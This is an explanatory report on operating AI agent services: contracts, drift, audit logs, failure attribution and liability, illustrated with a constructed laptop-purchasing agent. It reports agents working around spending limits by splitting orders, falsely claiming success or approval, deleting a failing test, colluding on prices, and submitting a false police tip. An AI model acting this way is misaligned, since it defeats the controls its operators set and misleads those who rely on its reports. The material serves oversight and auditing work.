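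A company can begin with a simulation on paper or in a spreadsheet. For the laptop supplier, the simulation needs only the number of agents, the supplier's capacity and the resending rule. If the problem depends on what agents decide, the company also needs simulated agents. The method of Willis and colleagues keeps the cost of these down and lets a person read each strategy and reject a dangerous one before release. However, because the strategies are fixed in code, the simulation cannot show how an agent would change its decisions after talking to others. Simulations also tend to include only the channels that designers intended, so they can miss cases like the Hugging Face incident, in which agents used a channel that nobody had intended.

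Testers can then vary the share of agents that use one model, the share with selfish instructions, and the share that rely on the same source of information. Ross and colleagues raised the proportion of agents in their market from zero to 100 per cent in steps of 20, with both neutral and misleading commentary. If they had tested only neutral commentary, they would have concluded that more agents always improve a market. A company can't test every mix, though, and it rarely knows which models its suppliers and competitors will use next month.

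Release in stages exposes the agents to real conditions, but a small stage can look perfectly safe. The constructed supplier shows why:

| Agents ordering at once | Slowest confirmation | Extra orders |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 minutes | 0 |
| 100 | 10 minutes | 0 |
| 150 | 15 minutes | 50 |
| 200 | 20 minutes | 100 |

Counting only duplicate orders would reveal no problem up to 100 agents. Confirmation time gives an earlier warning because it rises steadily towards the ten-minute limit. But each stage shows only that the system can cope with the load during that stage. A trial in June won't reveal the queue that forms if the companies all spend their remaining budgets in December.

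After release, someone has to monitor totals across agents as well as individual agents. Each company in the example sees one order and one permitted repeat, and only the supplier sees 300 orders from 200 customers. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by who can act: one organisation controls all the agents, several organisations follow agreed rules, or the agents meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. The laptop companies could agree with the supplier to share order counts, but in an open market there may be no one to ask for them.

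Monitoring totals can raise false alarms on busy days and miss sellers' agents that quietly keep prices high, since their totals may be very steady. Watching the messages between agents is also difficult. According to Anderson, OpenAI cleared the agents' original message board without recognising it, and the agents eventually set it up again. METR estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing, far more than most companies could spend on routine checks.

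A circuit breaker uses these measurements to stop further requests once a total crosses a limit. If the laptop supplier refused new orders whenever 100 were waiting, no accepted order would wait more than ten minutes and no agent would resend one. The refused agents should retry at random times, because retrying together would cause another surge. A breaker can also block urgent orders, and it does not prevent harm that builds up slowly below the limit. It also cannot recall orders that have already been sent.

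### How much of this is new

Engineers who build distributed systems, in which many computers work together over a network, have used identifiers for repeated requests for decades. They also make programs wait longer after each failed attempt, add random delays so that programs don't all retry together, and limit how many requests each user can send. Such a limit would probably have prevented most of the 2.4 million requests in Anthropic's queue. If the three agents that competed over one program had first needed to reserve it, two of them would have had to wait or ask a person.

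Beheshti and colleagues argue that developers of agents are repeating the mistakes of early distributed computing. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and reported that few deliberately connect agents across business functions. The companies' agents are more likely to interact by accident in a shared document, calendar or codebase, where ordinary remedies such as locks and version control already help.

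These remedies assume that the programs will keep following the same rules. A conventional program waits and tries again when refused, but an agent may look for another route. If each agent has its own limit, an agent that can create others may get more than its share, so the limit should apply to the whole company or budget. Reid and colleagues add that human organisations rely on deterrents such as dismissal, which do not work on agents, and on people escalating problems, which can be too slow to contain a fault.

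A remedy for one problem can also enable another. Anthropic suggests that a central forum could let agents agree on how to share a queue, but the sellers in its pricing experiment used a private channel to agree on minimum prices. For the constructed purchasing agent, order identifiers and request limits should come first because they are easy to add. They will not show whether its suppliers' agents have stopped competing, so a person in the purchasing department should still compare the prices the agent pays with those from sellers outside that market.

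## Agreeing service levels and managing change

A company that buys an agent service usually can't inspect the agent's instructions or run the provider's tests, so it has to rely on the provider's promises and on those promises remaining true after the service changes.

Telephone companies have used service level agreements since the late 1980s. A typical agreement names a quality such as availability, how to measure it, a threshold, and what the customer receives if the provider misses the threshold. This works well when any service that responds has also done its job, but an agent can respond within a second and still order the wrong laptops.

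### AgentSLA

In *AgentSLA*, Jouneaux and Cabot (2025) designed a language for writing service level agreements for agents. They started from ISO/IEC 25010, a standard that divides software quality into nine characteristics, such as reliability and security. They added output properties, such as conciseness and consistency, and sustainability, which covers the impact of training and running the model. They also put autonomy, meaning how much input the agent needs from its user, under the standard's heading for interaction.

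An AgentSLA agreement is a file in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. It lists guarantee terms, each with a scope (the agent it covers), any conditions for it to apply, and one or more objectives. The example in the paper has a single objective:

`"BoolExpression": {"type": "Comparison", "QoSMetric": "AVG TTFT", "operator": "LESS", "value": 1}`

Time to first token (TTFT) is the delay before the model produces its first piece of text. AVG TTFT is the average of this delay, in seconds, over the last ten messages, and the provider promises to keep it below one second. Each metric also has an uncertainty value to allow for variation between runs.

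Customers can't yet define their own metrics, such as "orders placed without the required approval". The published software checks that an agreement is well formed but doesn't monitor compliance. An agent that receives an agreement file through the A2A protocol will ignore it, because the protocol doesn't support such agreements.

### Nine measures of quality

Beheshti and colleagues propose nine measures for agent services. The last column assesses how far a customer could rely on each one today.

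| Quality | Proposed measure | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Time from goal to response | Yes |
| Availability | Share of time the service is up | Yes |
| Cost | Tokens or dollars per task | Yes |
| Policy compliance | Rate of broken constraints | Yes, for rules that code can check |
| Provenance completeness | Share of the path from goal to action that the logs cover | Partly, since someone must know what is missing |
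| Uncertainty calibration | Gap between stated confidence and accuracy | Partly, if someone grades enough results |
| Factual reliability | Rate of invented facts, precision of citations | Partly, because graders make mistakes |
| Human-oversight effectiveness | Share of harmful actions that reviewers stop | Only in tests with planted harmful actions |
| Goal fidelity | Goal-completion score | No valid general measure |

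Beheshti and colleagues themselves call validated metrics for these properties an open research problem. Goal fidelity is the hardest to measure. In the hypothetical purchasing case, the four split orders would get a perfect score for completion because the department received the laptops it asked for.

A promise is of little use if the customer can't tell when the provider has broken it. *AI Sessions for Network-Exposed AI-as-a-Service* (2026) requires every promise to be falsifiable at the boundary between customer and service. Under this rule, an agreement can promise response times and completion rates, but not that the agent will pursue the customer's real goal. A customer can still check parts of that broader promise, such as whether a manager approved each large purchase.

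*Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) adds that the contract should state how much uncertainty is tolerable and how to limit extra costs, because an agent can retry, branch out and delegate work.

### What providers promise in 2026

Most commercial agreements are less ambitious. commercetools' *Standard Service Level Agreement for AI Agents* promises 99.0 per cent availability, which allows 7.2 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. An agent counts as available if it accepts a well-formed request and returns a response in the right format without a server error. The agreement explicitly excludes correctness, task success, speed and changes in the behaviour of other companies' models, so an agent that split every large order could still record 100 per cent availability for the month.

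According to Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026), providers sell most agents under standard software terms with little or no change. The firm advises on such contracts, so it has some interest in finding them inadequate, but the commercetools agreement fits its description.

Some providers do promise results. Intercom pays customers with more than 250,000 conversations a month $1 million if Fin, its customer-service agent, resolves less than 65 per cent of conversations. That threshold is 11 percentage points below Fin's reported average of 76 per cent. Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025) offers new, smaller customers a refund of what they have spent on Fin if they ask within 90 days and have used it for at least 250 paid conversations.

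Lawyers recommend going further. Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) suggests terms borrowed from outsourcing contracts, such as a requirement that the agent process 99 per cent of invoices correctly against the purchase order, with credits for the customer when it falls short. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation Part 2* (2025) describes clauses that oblige a vendor to pause or retrain an agent whose performance drifts, even if the agent is still technically available.

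### Who decides that a task is complete

Any promise about results depends on who measures them. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026), agents had 30 seconds to copy a file to another site of a live storage network. A separate program checked the target site every three seconds until the deadline and recorded the task as fulfilled, violated or, if it lacked readable evidence, not determined.

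Agents missed the deadline in 23 of 56 trials but reported success in 21 of those. They also failed to report completion in nine of the 33 trials that met the deadline. Monitoring for failed calls and unhealthy servers, similar to the checks behind an availability promise, accepted 14 of the 23 trials that missed the deadline. When transfers were deliberately delayed, all 56 trials missed the deadline and the same monitoring accepted 47 of them.

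In a further 112 trials, the program withheld each completion report until it had confirmed that the file had arrived, and helped the agent recover if the file was missing. It eventually confirmed 109 copies, and later checks contradicted none of them. It marked the other three trials as unverified. It kept missed deadlines on record even when the file arrived later. For the two models with direct billing, the checks raised the cost of model use by 5 to 17 per cent.

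The program compared the file's size but not its contents, and a purchase is harder to verify than a copied file. Still, a purchasing provider could count an order as complete only when the supplier's confirmation and the company's ledger both show it, whatever the agent reports.

### One month's error budget

An error budget is the number of failures that a promise allows in a given period. The provider may keep releasing changes until it has used up the budget. It then stops releasing them and fixes the service.

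Song applies this to agents by sorting every run into one of five classes: prohibited action, incorrect conclusion, avoidable abstention, appropriate abstention and correct resolution. Abstentions include referring the request to a person, and are avoidable if the agent had the evidence and authority to act. Both prohibited actions and avoidable abstentions need limits, because an agent could avoid every forbidden order by referring every purchase to a manager.

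Suppose a provider offers the constructed purchasing agent to 60 companies that make 20 purchases each in November, or 1,200 runs in total:

| Outcome | Limit | Allowed | Seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited action | None | 0 | 1 |
| Incorrect conclusion | 2% | 24 | 17 |
| Avoidable abstention | 5% | 60 | 41 |
| Appropriate abstention | No limit | – | 96 |
| Correct resolution | No limit | – | 1,045 |

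Under a combined budget of 84 failures, the provider's 59 failures would not stop new releases. With separate budgets, the one order placed without approval is enough to stop them. Until it fixes the fault, the provider also goes back to having the agent draft purchases of that kind for an employee to submit.

A good fix is for the harness to block orders that lack approval, which leaves the agent free to handle the rest. This is better than hastily making the agent refer everything above 3,000 euros. Under that rule, for example, the agent might take no prohibited actions in December but make 130 avoidable abstentions, more than twice the budget.

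The same limits work badly when applied to one customer's results for a single month. With 20 purchases, a 5 per cent limit allows one avoidable abstention. An agent with a true rate of 3 per cent would exceed the limit in about 12 per cent of months, while one with a true rate of 10 per cent would stay within it in 39 per cent. Pooling all customers gives a more reliable figure but can hide the fact that one customer accounts for most of the failures, so the provider should also report each customer's results over a longer period.

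### Changes outside the code

An agent may start to behave differently even though nobody has edited its code. The company may have lowered its approval limit, a supplier's website may have started quoting prices without tax, or the ledger may no longer include card purchases. The model may also have changed, because providers retire old versions. *AI Assurance* (2026) reports that they do so within 12 to 18 months of general release, and recommends treating each migration to a new version as a separate release.

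A model that is better overall can still be worse at particular tasks. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 questions to three OpenAI models, 50 times each. The average score on an instruction-following test rose by 1.9 percentage points between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The success rate rose reliably, by at least 20 points, on 11.3 per cent of the questions and fell by at least as much on 8.3 per cent. The average then fell with the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 when the scoring ignored small differences in format. A person reading the answers might not notice these differences, but a program that expects an exact format could fail.

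*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent keeps its role, memory and rules but the underlying model changes. Under pressure to break workplace rules, the agents complied in between 93.8 and 97.1 per cent of their decisions, depending on the model. Two of the three possible model swaps changed the compliance rate by more than rerunning the same model did. These differences were small, at 3.3 and 2.5 percentage points, and the second was only just statistically significant. In every run, every agent had first declared a strong commitment to the rules, so asking a new version whether it will comply does not test whether it will.

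Some apparent changes in a service may be due to chance. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next, and treats this as a sign of unannounced changes to the provider's infrastructure. Random variation between runs could explain a single failure equally well.

### Release manifests

To know what changed, a provider needs a record of what it was running. Song's release manifest lists the exact version of every part released together:

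- the behaviour contract and the agent's instructions
- the model
- the tools' interfaces and the definitions of business terms, such as what counts as one need
- the grading rubrics and the test results

A second record ties each run to its manifest. If a release goes wrong, the provider restores the whole earlier manifest, not just the old model, because nobody has tested that model with the newer instructions.

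The agent's memory belongs in the record too. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) had old and new models read each other's stored memories. Kang and colleagues report that memories stored in fixed fields transferred reliably, while those compressed into notes in ordinary language shifted accuracy by 9 to 13 points, depending on the direction of the change.

A manifest can't prevent every change. Suppliers' prices will change, and a model's owner will eventually withdraw the old version. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) also found that returning to an older model can break more cases than the upgrade did. For example, if an upgrade fixes 60 cases and breaks 20, reversing it breaks the 60 again.

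### Measuring drift

Unannounced changes can be detected only through the agent's behaviour. AgentSLA measures drift by subtracting a metric's average in one period from its average in the next. This catches a sudden drop but can miss a slow one. If the share of correct orders falls by half a percentage point a week, each weekly comparison shows only a small drop, but the loss after 26 weeks is 13 points.

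Bhardwaj's *Agent Behavioral Contracts* compares the agent with a fixed reference instead. As Bhardwaj and colleagues restate the formula, drift at time t is:

D(t) = 0.6 × D_compliance(t) + 0.4 × D_distributional(t)

The weights are defaults. D_compliance is the weighted share of rules that the agent is breaking. D_distributional compares P, the mix of actions in a recent window, with Q, the mix in a session known to comply. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where M is the average of P and Q:

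JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The result is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no action in common.

Suppose the purchasing agent's reference mix is 50 per cent price searches, 30 per cent ledger checks and 20 per cent orders. After a model change, it begins to split purchases and the mix becomes 50, 10 and 40 per cent. The divergence is about 0.06. If the agent breaks no written rule, D is 0.4 × 0.06, or about 0.025. Breaking one of ten equally weighted rules, even a trivial one about tone, would add 0.06 to D. Because the combined score can rank order splitting as less serious than a trivial rule breach, operators should watch the two terms separately. A busy December could also change the mix harmlessly, so operators should check the traces before concluding that a high score indicates a fault.

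### From a forced change to retirement

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent as soon as the model's owner releases a new version, discarding the old reference behaviour, and reinstating the agent only after it passes validation again. This makes sense if the agent is already running on the new version. If the old version is still available, the provider can keep the agent running on it while testing the new one, which avoids an interruption.

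*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests whenever the model, the instructions or the underlying documents change. Song compares the two versions on the same cases with McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where they differ. If a cases pass only with the new version and b only with the old, the statistic is:

χ² = (|a − b| − 1)² / (a + b)

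With 200 cases, a = 14 and b = 6, the new version is ahead by four percentage points. But χ² is 49/20 = 2.45, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level, so the gain may be due to chance. A developer should still read the six new failures, because one of them may be an order placed without approval.

The provider can then give the new version a small share of live work. With 5 per cent of the constructed service's runs, the new version would handle 60 in a month. If it broke a hard rule in 1 per cent of runs, the provider would have only a 45 per cent chance of seeing even one violation that month. A first month with no observed violations is therefore enough to justify a larger share of the work, but not a full release.

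Retiring an agent service has received less attention, and Beheshti and colleagues list it among the open questions. To retire a purchasing agent, its provider would at least have to stop accepting new goals, hand over open orders, withdraw the agent's credentials and keep its records.

### Sending each fault to the right place

When a run goes wrong, developers tend to edit the agent's instructions, which can break something else. Song instead compares every live run with the contract and the test scenarios to find what has to change. The purchasing examples are constructed:

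| Finding | Example | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The contract and a scenario cover the case, but the agent failed | It used last week's price | The code, instructions or data source |
| A rule covers the case, but no scenario does | It enlarged an existing order past the limit | The scenario library |
| The contract is silent or ambiguous | An employee asks to lease laptops | The contract, through its owner |
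| The evidence is insufficient | The supplier's reply is missing | Nothing yet; the run stays unassessed |

Software matches runs to scenarios first by their recorded details, such as the trigger and the tools used, and then by similarity of content. It groups runs that match no scenario, so a cluster of leasing requests would reveal an unplanned use. A harmful run can still count as correct, as the four laptop orders would have under the first contract, so people also need to review a sample of successful runs.

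Automatic sorting also makes mistakes. Orzechowski and colleagues used a program to classify each missed deadline as caused by the agent or the storage service. Its classification matched the researchers' blind judgement in 28 of the 39 cases without a deliberate fault.

### Registries, certificates and replacements

Beheshti and colleagues expect registries of agent services to include reputations, prices and certificates. A certificate would confirm that a service meets the safety and legal requirements of a field such as healthcare, whereas a benchmark compares services on standard tasks. It is still unclear how to certify a service whose model and tools keep changing. A certificate should at least name the release manifest it covers, because the version it describes may no longer exist.

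Registries were meant to make services easy to replace. A customer can usually switch between two conventional services after a few tests if both accept the same request and carry out the same documented operation. But two purchasing agents with identical interfaces may choose different suppliers, ask for approval at different points and fail on different requests. Even if both succeed 95 per cent of the time, a company that mostly buys furniture will get a much worse service from an agent whose failures are nearly all furniture orders.

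Before switching agents, the company should run its own past cases through both under the same contract, and compare which cases fail as well as how many. It also has to transfer the work in progress, including running totals of spending. Suppose the old agent has spent 4,500 euros on a need that then requires a second order of the same size. If the new agent starts its running total at zero, it can place that order without approval, and the company will have spent 9,000 euros that no manager reviewed.

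## Reconstructing what happened and finding the cause

Suppose that, in the constructed purchasing case, an auditor finds the four laptop orders three months later. The invoices show what the company bought, but not who wanted the laptops, which spending rule applied that day, or why there are four orders. No component was faulty, so the auditor has to reconstruct the decisions that led from the request to the orders.

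### What the record must contain

Deng and colleagues want every agent service to expose its traces, logs, policies, versions and audit records, along with the points where people can intervene. An outsider who wants to follow one run from goal to effect needs at least the following:

| Record | What it would show about the laptops |
|---|---|
| Authority | Who made the request, and under which delegation contract |
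| Versions | The release manifest, including the spending rule in force that day |
| Plan | Whether the agent intended four orders from the start |
| Data read | The offers, prices and ledger entries the agent had seen |
| Tool calls | The arguments, reply and time of each call |
| Approvals | Whether a manager approved, and what the manager saw |
| Refusals | Whether the harness had already blocked a larger order |
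| Resulting state | Four orders in the supplier's system and in the ledger |

Refusals can help explain why an agent acted as it did, but they are easy to leave out of the record. Beheshti and colleagues list the contents of an agent's provenance graph, from the user's goal to the final action, and include neither refusals nor the resulting state. If the harness had blocked a single order for 18,000 euros a minute earlier, the agent probably split the laptop purchase to get around the limit. If there was no such refusal, it may have split the purchase because no supplier had enough laptops in stock.

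The harness should write this record, because agents' own reports are unreliable. In the design by Kaul and colleagues, each checked action produces a signed receipt containing the action, the exact versions of the delegation and rules that applied, the verdict under each, and the outcome. An outside auditor can later rerun the check and confirm that those rules give that verdict. But the receipt doesn't show that the rules were adequate. Under the original spending limit, each of the four laptop orders would produce a valid receipt.

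### A provenance graph of the four orders

Separate receipts don't show that the orders belong together. A provenance graph does, by linking each result to what it came from. The World Wide Web Consortium published a standard vocabulary for such graphs, PROV, in 2013. It has three basic terms:

- An entity is a thing, such as a request, a rule or an order.
- An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities.
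- An agent is any person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity, so the term covers the employee as well as the purchasing software.

A small graph for the first laptop order might contain these links:

| From | PROV relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (activity) | used | Laptop request (entity) |
| Purchase plan (entity) | wasGeneratedBy | Planning (activity) |
| Limit check 1 (activity) | used | Spending rule, version 1 (entity) |
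| Verdict 1, "permitted" (entity) | wasGeneratedBy | Limit check 1 (activity) |
| Placing order 1 (activity) | used | Purchase plan and verdict 1 (entities) |
| Order 1, 4,500 euros (entity) | wasGeneratedBy | Placing order 1 (activity) |
| Placing order 1 (activity) | wasAssociatedWith | Purchasing software (agent) |
| Purchasing software (agent) | actedOnBehalfOf | Employee (agent) |

The other three orders have the same links, with their own checks and verdicts. When the auditor follows the links back from each order, all four paths lead to the same plan and the same request. The orders add up to 18,000 euros, and no path leads to a manager's approval. A program could run the same search over every request, whichever suppliers the agent used. The search would miss an employee who split the purchase into four requests.

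A PROV graph may be incomplete, so an approval missing from it needs the same caution as a ledger search that finds no match. The auditor can conclude that nobody gave approval only if the ordering system accepts approvals through a single channel and the harness records everything on that channel.

### What tracing standards capture

Many companies already collect part of this record with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing requests across programs. A trace consists of spans, each covering one operation, with a start time, an end time and a link to the span that started it. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, which were still in development in early 2026, defined spans for calling a model, running a tool and invoking an agent. They also standardized the names of details such as the model and the number of tokens.

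By default, those conventions left out the text of messages and the arguments and results of tool calls, because they may be sensitive. The auditor would learn that the ordering tool ran four times, but not what the orders cost. The conventions also had no standard fields for the spending rule, a manager's approval or the state of the ledger afterwards. Developers can add their own fields, but another company's software won't be able to interpret them. Links between spans show which operation started another, but not which data influenced a decision.

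### Privacy, storage and tampering

Recording everything risks exposing sensitive information. A request for a special keyboard may reveal an employee's medical condition, and suppliers' offers may be confidential. A company can restrict who reads the full text and delete it sooner than the list of actions, but an investigation that starts after the deletion will have less evidence.

Storage costs depend largely on how the company records model calls, because the model receives the whole conversation at every step. If a run has 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, storing every input in full takes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens, or about 10 megabytes. Storing only the new text takes 100,000 tokens, or 0.4 megabytes. Either is cheap for the constructed service's 1,200 runs a month, but 100 million runs would take about 1,000 terabytes in full or 40 terabytes with only the new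 text. Operators often save space by keeping a random sample of traces, but a 5 per cent sample would probably have discarded the laptop run. It is safer to decide whether to keep a trace after the run ends, and to keep the trace of every run that changed something outside the harness.

To make tampering visible, the harness can chain its entries together. H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes if the text does. Each entry rᵢ gets a code that also depends on the one before:

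hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

If someone edits the third entry, its code and all later ones no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so an outside party should regularly receive a copy of the latest code. The chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. Kaul and colleagues similarly assume that the signing keys stay secret and that the store of receipts allows additions but no edits.

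Such a store conflicts with a legal duty to delete personal data. One solution is to keep the text elsewhere and put only its hash in the chain, computed from the text and a random secret. The company can then delete the text and the secret without breaking the chain. If the hash were computed from the text alone, anyone could recover a short text such as a name by hashing likely names until one matched.

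### Comparing the report, the log and the state

With a trustworthy log, an investigator can compare what the agent reported, what it did and what is now true. Each pair can disagree for a different reason, as these constructed cases show:

| Agent's report | Log | Supplier and ledger | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order placed | Ordering tool returned success | No order | The supplier lost or cancelled it |
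| Order failed | Ordering tool timed out | Order exists | The order went through but the reply was lost |
| Order placed with approval | No approval request | Order exists | The report is false |
| Four orders placed | Four successful calls | Four orders exist | All agree, and the purchase still had no review |

Agents also make false reports in real work. For the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. About 2 per cent contained a severe misrepresentation of success, and some agents claimed approval that a reviewing agent had not given. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format and then reported that the tests were converted. Comparing the report with the files would have exposed this.

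The agent had mentioned the deletion in its written reasoning, the text a model produces before it acts, so that text can reveal more than the final report. But it isn't a reliable account of why the agent acted. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Still, if the purchasing agent wrote that it split the order because stock was low, the auditor should treat this as a hypothesis and test it by rerunning the purchase with plenty of stock.

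### Replaying a run with one step changed

Such a rerun is a counterfactual test, which asks whether the result would have been different without the suspected cause. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a trajectory τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. The investigator replaces step i with a correct action, lets the agent continue, and calls the new trajectory τ⁽ⁱ⁾. Step i is decisive if:

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ⁾) = 0

There may be several such steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure. In the laptop run, that step is the plan. If the investigator replaces it with a plan for one order of 18,000 euros, the limit check sends the order to a manager. Replacing the spending rule with one that counts total spending on the need also prevents the failure, but the rule isn't a step in the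 trajectory. An investigator who only looks for a step will blame the agent and leave the contract unchanged.

A single rerun from the beginning may avoid the split by chance, whatever the investigator changes. A better test keeps the recorded steps up to the one in question, runs the rest many times with and without the change, and compares the failure rates. This may be impossible if the provider has withdrawn the model, or if the changed run contacts a supplier whose replies nobody recorded.

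### When either cause would have been enough

Changing one thing at a time fails when two causes were each sufficient. In a variation on the constructed case, the harness doesn't check orders and the agent must ask for approval itself. It places one order for 18,000 euros without asking. It had read an outdated policy page that gave the limit as 20,000 euros, and a supplier's offer that falsely claimed a manager had already approved the purchase. The investigator replays each combination 50 times:

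| Outdated page | False claim | Runs without an approval request |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 48 |
| Removed | Present | 47 |
| Present | Removed | 46 |
| Removed | Removed | 2 |

Removing either one barely changes the result, so a test of single changes would clear both.

Legal theorists have a better test for such cases. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré set out the idea in 1959, and Richard Wright later named it the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result but would not have been sufficient without it. The outdated page, the agent's access to the ordering tool and the missing check were enough to produce an unapproved order. The page is a cause because the other two conditions would not have been enough without it. By the same reasoning, the false claim is also a cause.

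The test fits agents imperfectly. In two of the 50 runs with both conditions present, the agent still asked for approval, so "sufficient" can only mean "very likely", and someone has to decide how likely. The test also counts the agent's access to the ordering tool as a cause, and doesn't rank it against the others. Testing every combination soon takes a large number of runs. Ten suspected causes have 1,024 combinations, or 51,200 runs at 50 replays each, so an investigator first has to shorten the list using the provenance graph and the written reasoning.

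### Programs that look for the failing step

A less demanding approach is to have a language model read the trace and identify the agent and the step that caused the failure. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues introduced this task, failure attribution, in 2025 with a benchmark called Who&When. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) reports that the benchmark contains 184 failed runs, 126 from teams of agents assembled by an algorithm and 58 from a hand-built team. Human experts discussed each run until they agreed on the agent and step at fault. The best results in 2025 were 53.5 per cent accuracy in identifying the agent and 14.2 per cent in identifying the step.

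The agent responsible for a failure is easier to identify than the step because there are fewer candidates. In a run with four agents and 50 steps, a random guess picks the right agent 25 per cent of the time and the right step 2 per cent of the time. An agent may also take many steps, so a program can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

Methods have improved since. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces how an error spreads from step to step, and its method had the best step accuracy of those it compared on both parts of the benchmark. Every method was still markedly less accurate at finding the right step than at finding the right agent. When a model simply screened the logs of the hand-built team, it found the right agent in 53 per cent of runs and the right step in 19 per cent, compared with 42 and 29 per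 cent on the other runs. At that accuracy, an auditor would still have to read most of the trace.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports a more lenient score, which counts a prediction as correct if it falls within a fixed number of steps of the right one. This score is useful to a person who will read the surrounding steps, but not to a program that acts on the prediction, because the step before the first laptop order may be a harmless price search.

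Who&When is also easier than a real investigation in one respect. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) notes that each case includes the correct answer to the task, which an investigator looking into a purchase would not have. *BLADE* (2026) therefore gives every method only the task and the trajectory, and removes any data that would reveal where a benchmark's designers had planted an error. The agents in Who&When also used GPT-4o, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), and newer agents may fail in subtler ways.

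A larger successor, Who&When Pro, uses planted errors instead of relying on experts to decide the cause afterwards. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the benchmark's designers took successful runs, inserted one controlled error into each, and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. This is the counterfactual test in reverse, and it gives much firmer evidence that the labelled step mattered. But because each run had succeeded before the change, the benchmark leaves out failures with two sufficient causes. Planted errors may also be more obvious than natural ones. Another benchmark, Aegis-Bench, has 24,843 planted errors in 9,533 failed runs, or about 2.6 per run, so it makes little sense to look for a single culprit there.

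### The false police tip

All these methods start after somebody has noticed a failure. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model had no such information, but it wrote that it had seen someone matching the description near the scene. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

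Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found it in the website's records, where it had been since July, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That was partly luck, because the tip went to spam for reasons the police have not explained. The website's record was accurate, but for more than two months nobody had a reason to look at it, so nobody could correct the tip or take responsibility for it.

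Searching records is hard at this scale. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. The company noticed them in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth case, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At one minute each, reviewing those would have taken one person about 90 years of full-time work. The wider search found no further cases of similar severity.

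A company with one purchasing agent has a much easier job. Each night, a program can list every request whose orders total more than 5,000 euros without a recorded approval, and send the list to a named person in finance. The four laptop orders would have been on the list the next morning, when the company might still have been able to cancel them.

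## Assigning responsibility and liability

If the company in the constructed case discovers the four laptop orders too late to cancel them, the party that has to explain the purchase may not be the one that has to bear the loss.

Causing a harm, being answerable for it and paying for it are separate matters. A party causes a harm if its action helped produce the harm, which investigators can check with causal tests and records. A party is answerable if others can require it to explain what happened and put it right. The party that pays is the one that finally bears the loss. For example, when a delivery driver dents a parked car, the driver caused the damage, the employer usually has to answer to the car's owner, and the employer's insurer pays.

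An AI purchasing agent can cause a loss, but it owns nothing and cannot be sued. The people and companies involved with it therefore have to answer for the loss and pay for it.

### The chain of parties

Six parties had some part in the four laptop orders:

| Party | Role in the constructed case | What it could foresee | What it could control |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Employee who asked for laptops | That a large purchase needs a review | The wording of the request |
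| Deploying organisation | Company that uses the agent | That a limit on each order invites splitting | The spending rule, the agent's credentials and the approvers |
| Agent provider | Firm that built and runs the agent | That its agents split orders, if its tests or other customers had shown this | Instructions, harness, tests and choice of model |
| Model provider | Developer of the language model | That the model may work around limits, but not what this company's limit was for | Training, documentation and notice of changes |
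| Tool provider | Maker of the ordering system | That the system checks each order separately | The limit check and its description |
| Platform | Marketplace that listed the agent | Problems that other buyers had reported | Which agents it lists, and on what evidence |

The company and the provider differ in what they can foresee and what they can control. The company wrote the spending rule but has seen only its own purchases. The provider may have seen the same trick at a dozen customers but can't rewrite a customer's rule without permission. A sensible allocation gives each duty to the party that can perform it and requires anyone who knows about a danger to tell whoever can prevent it.

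### One purchase under two contracts

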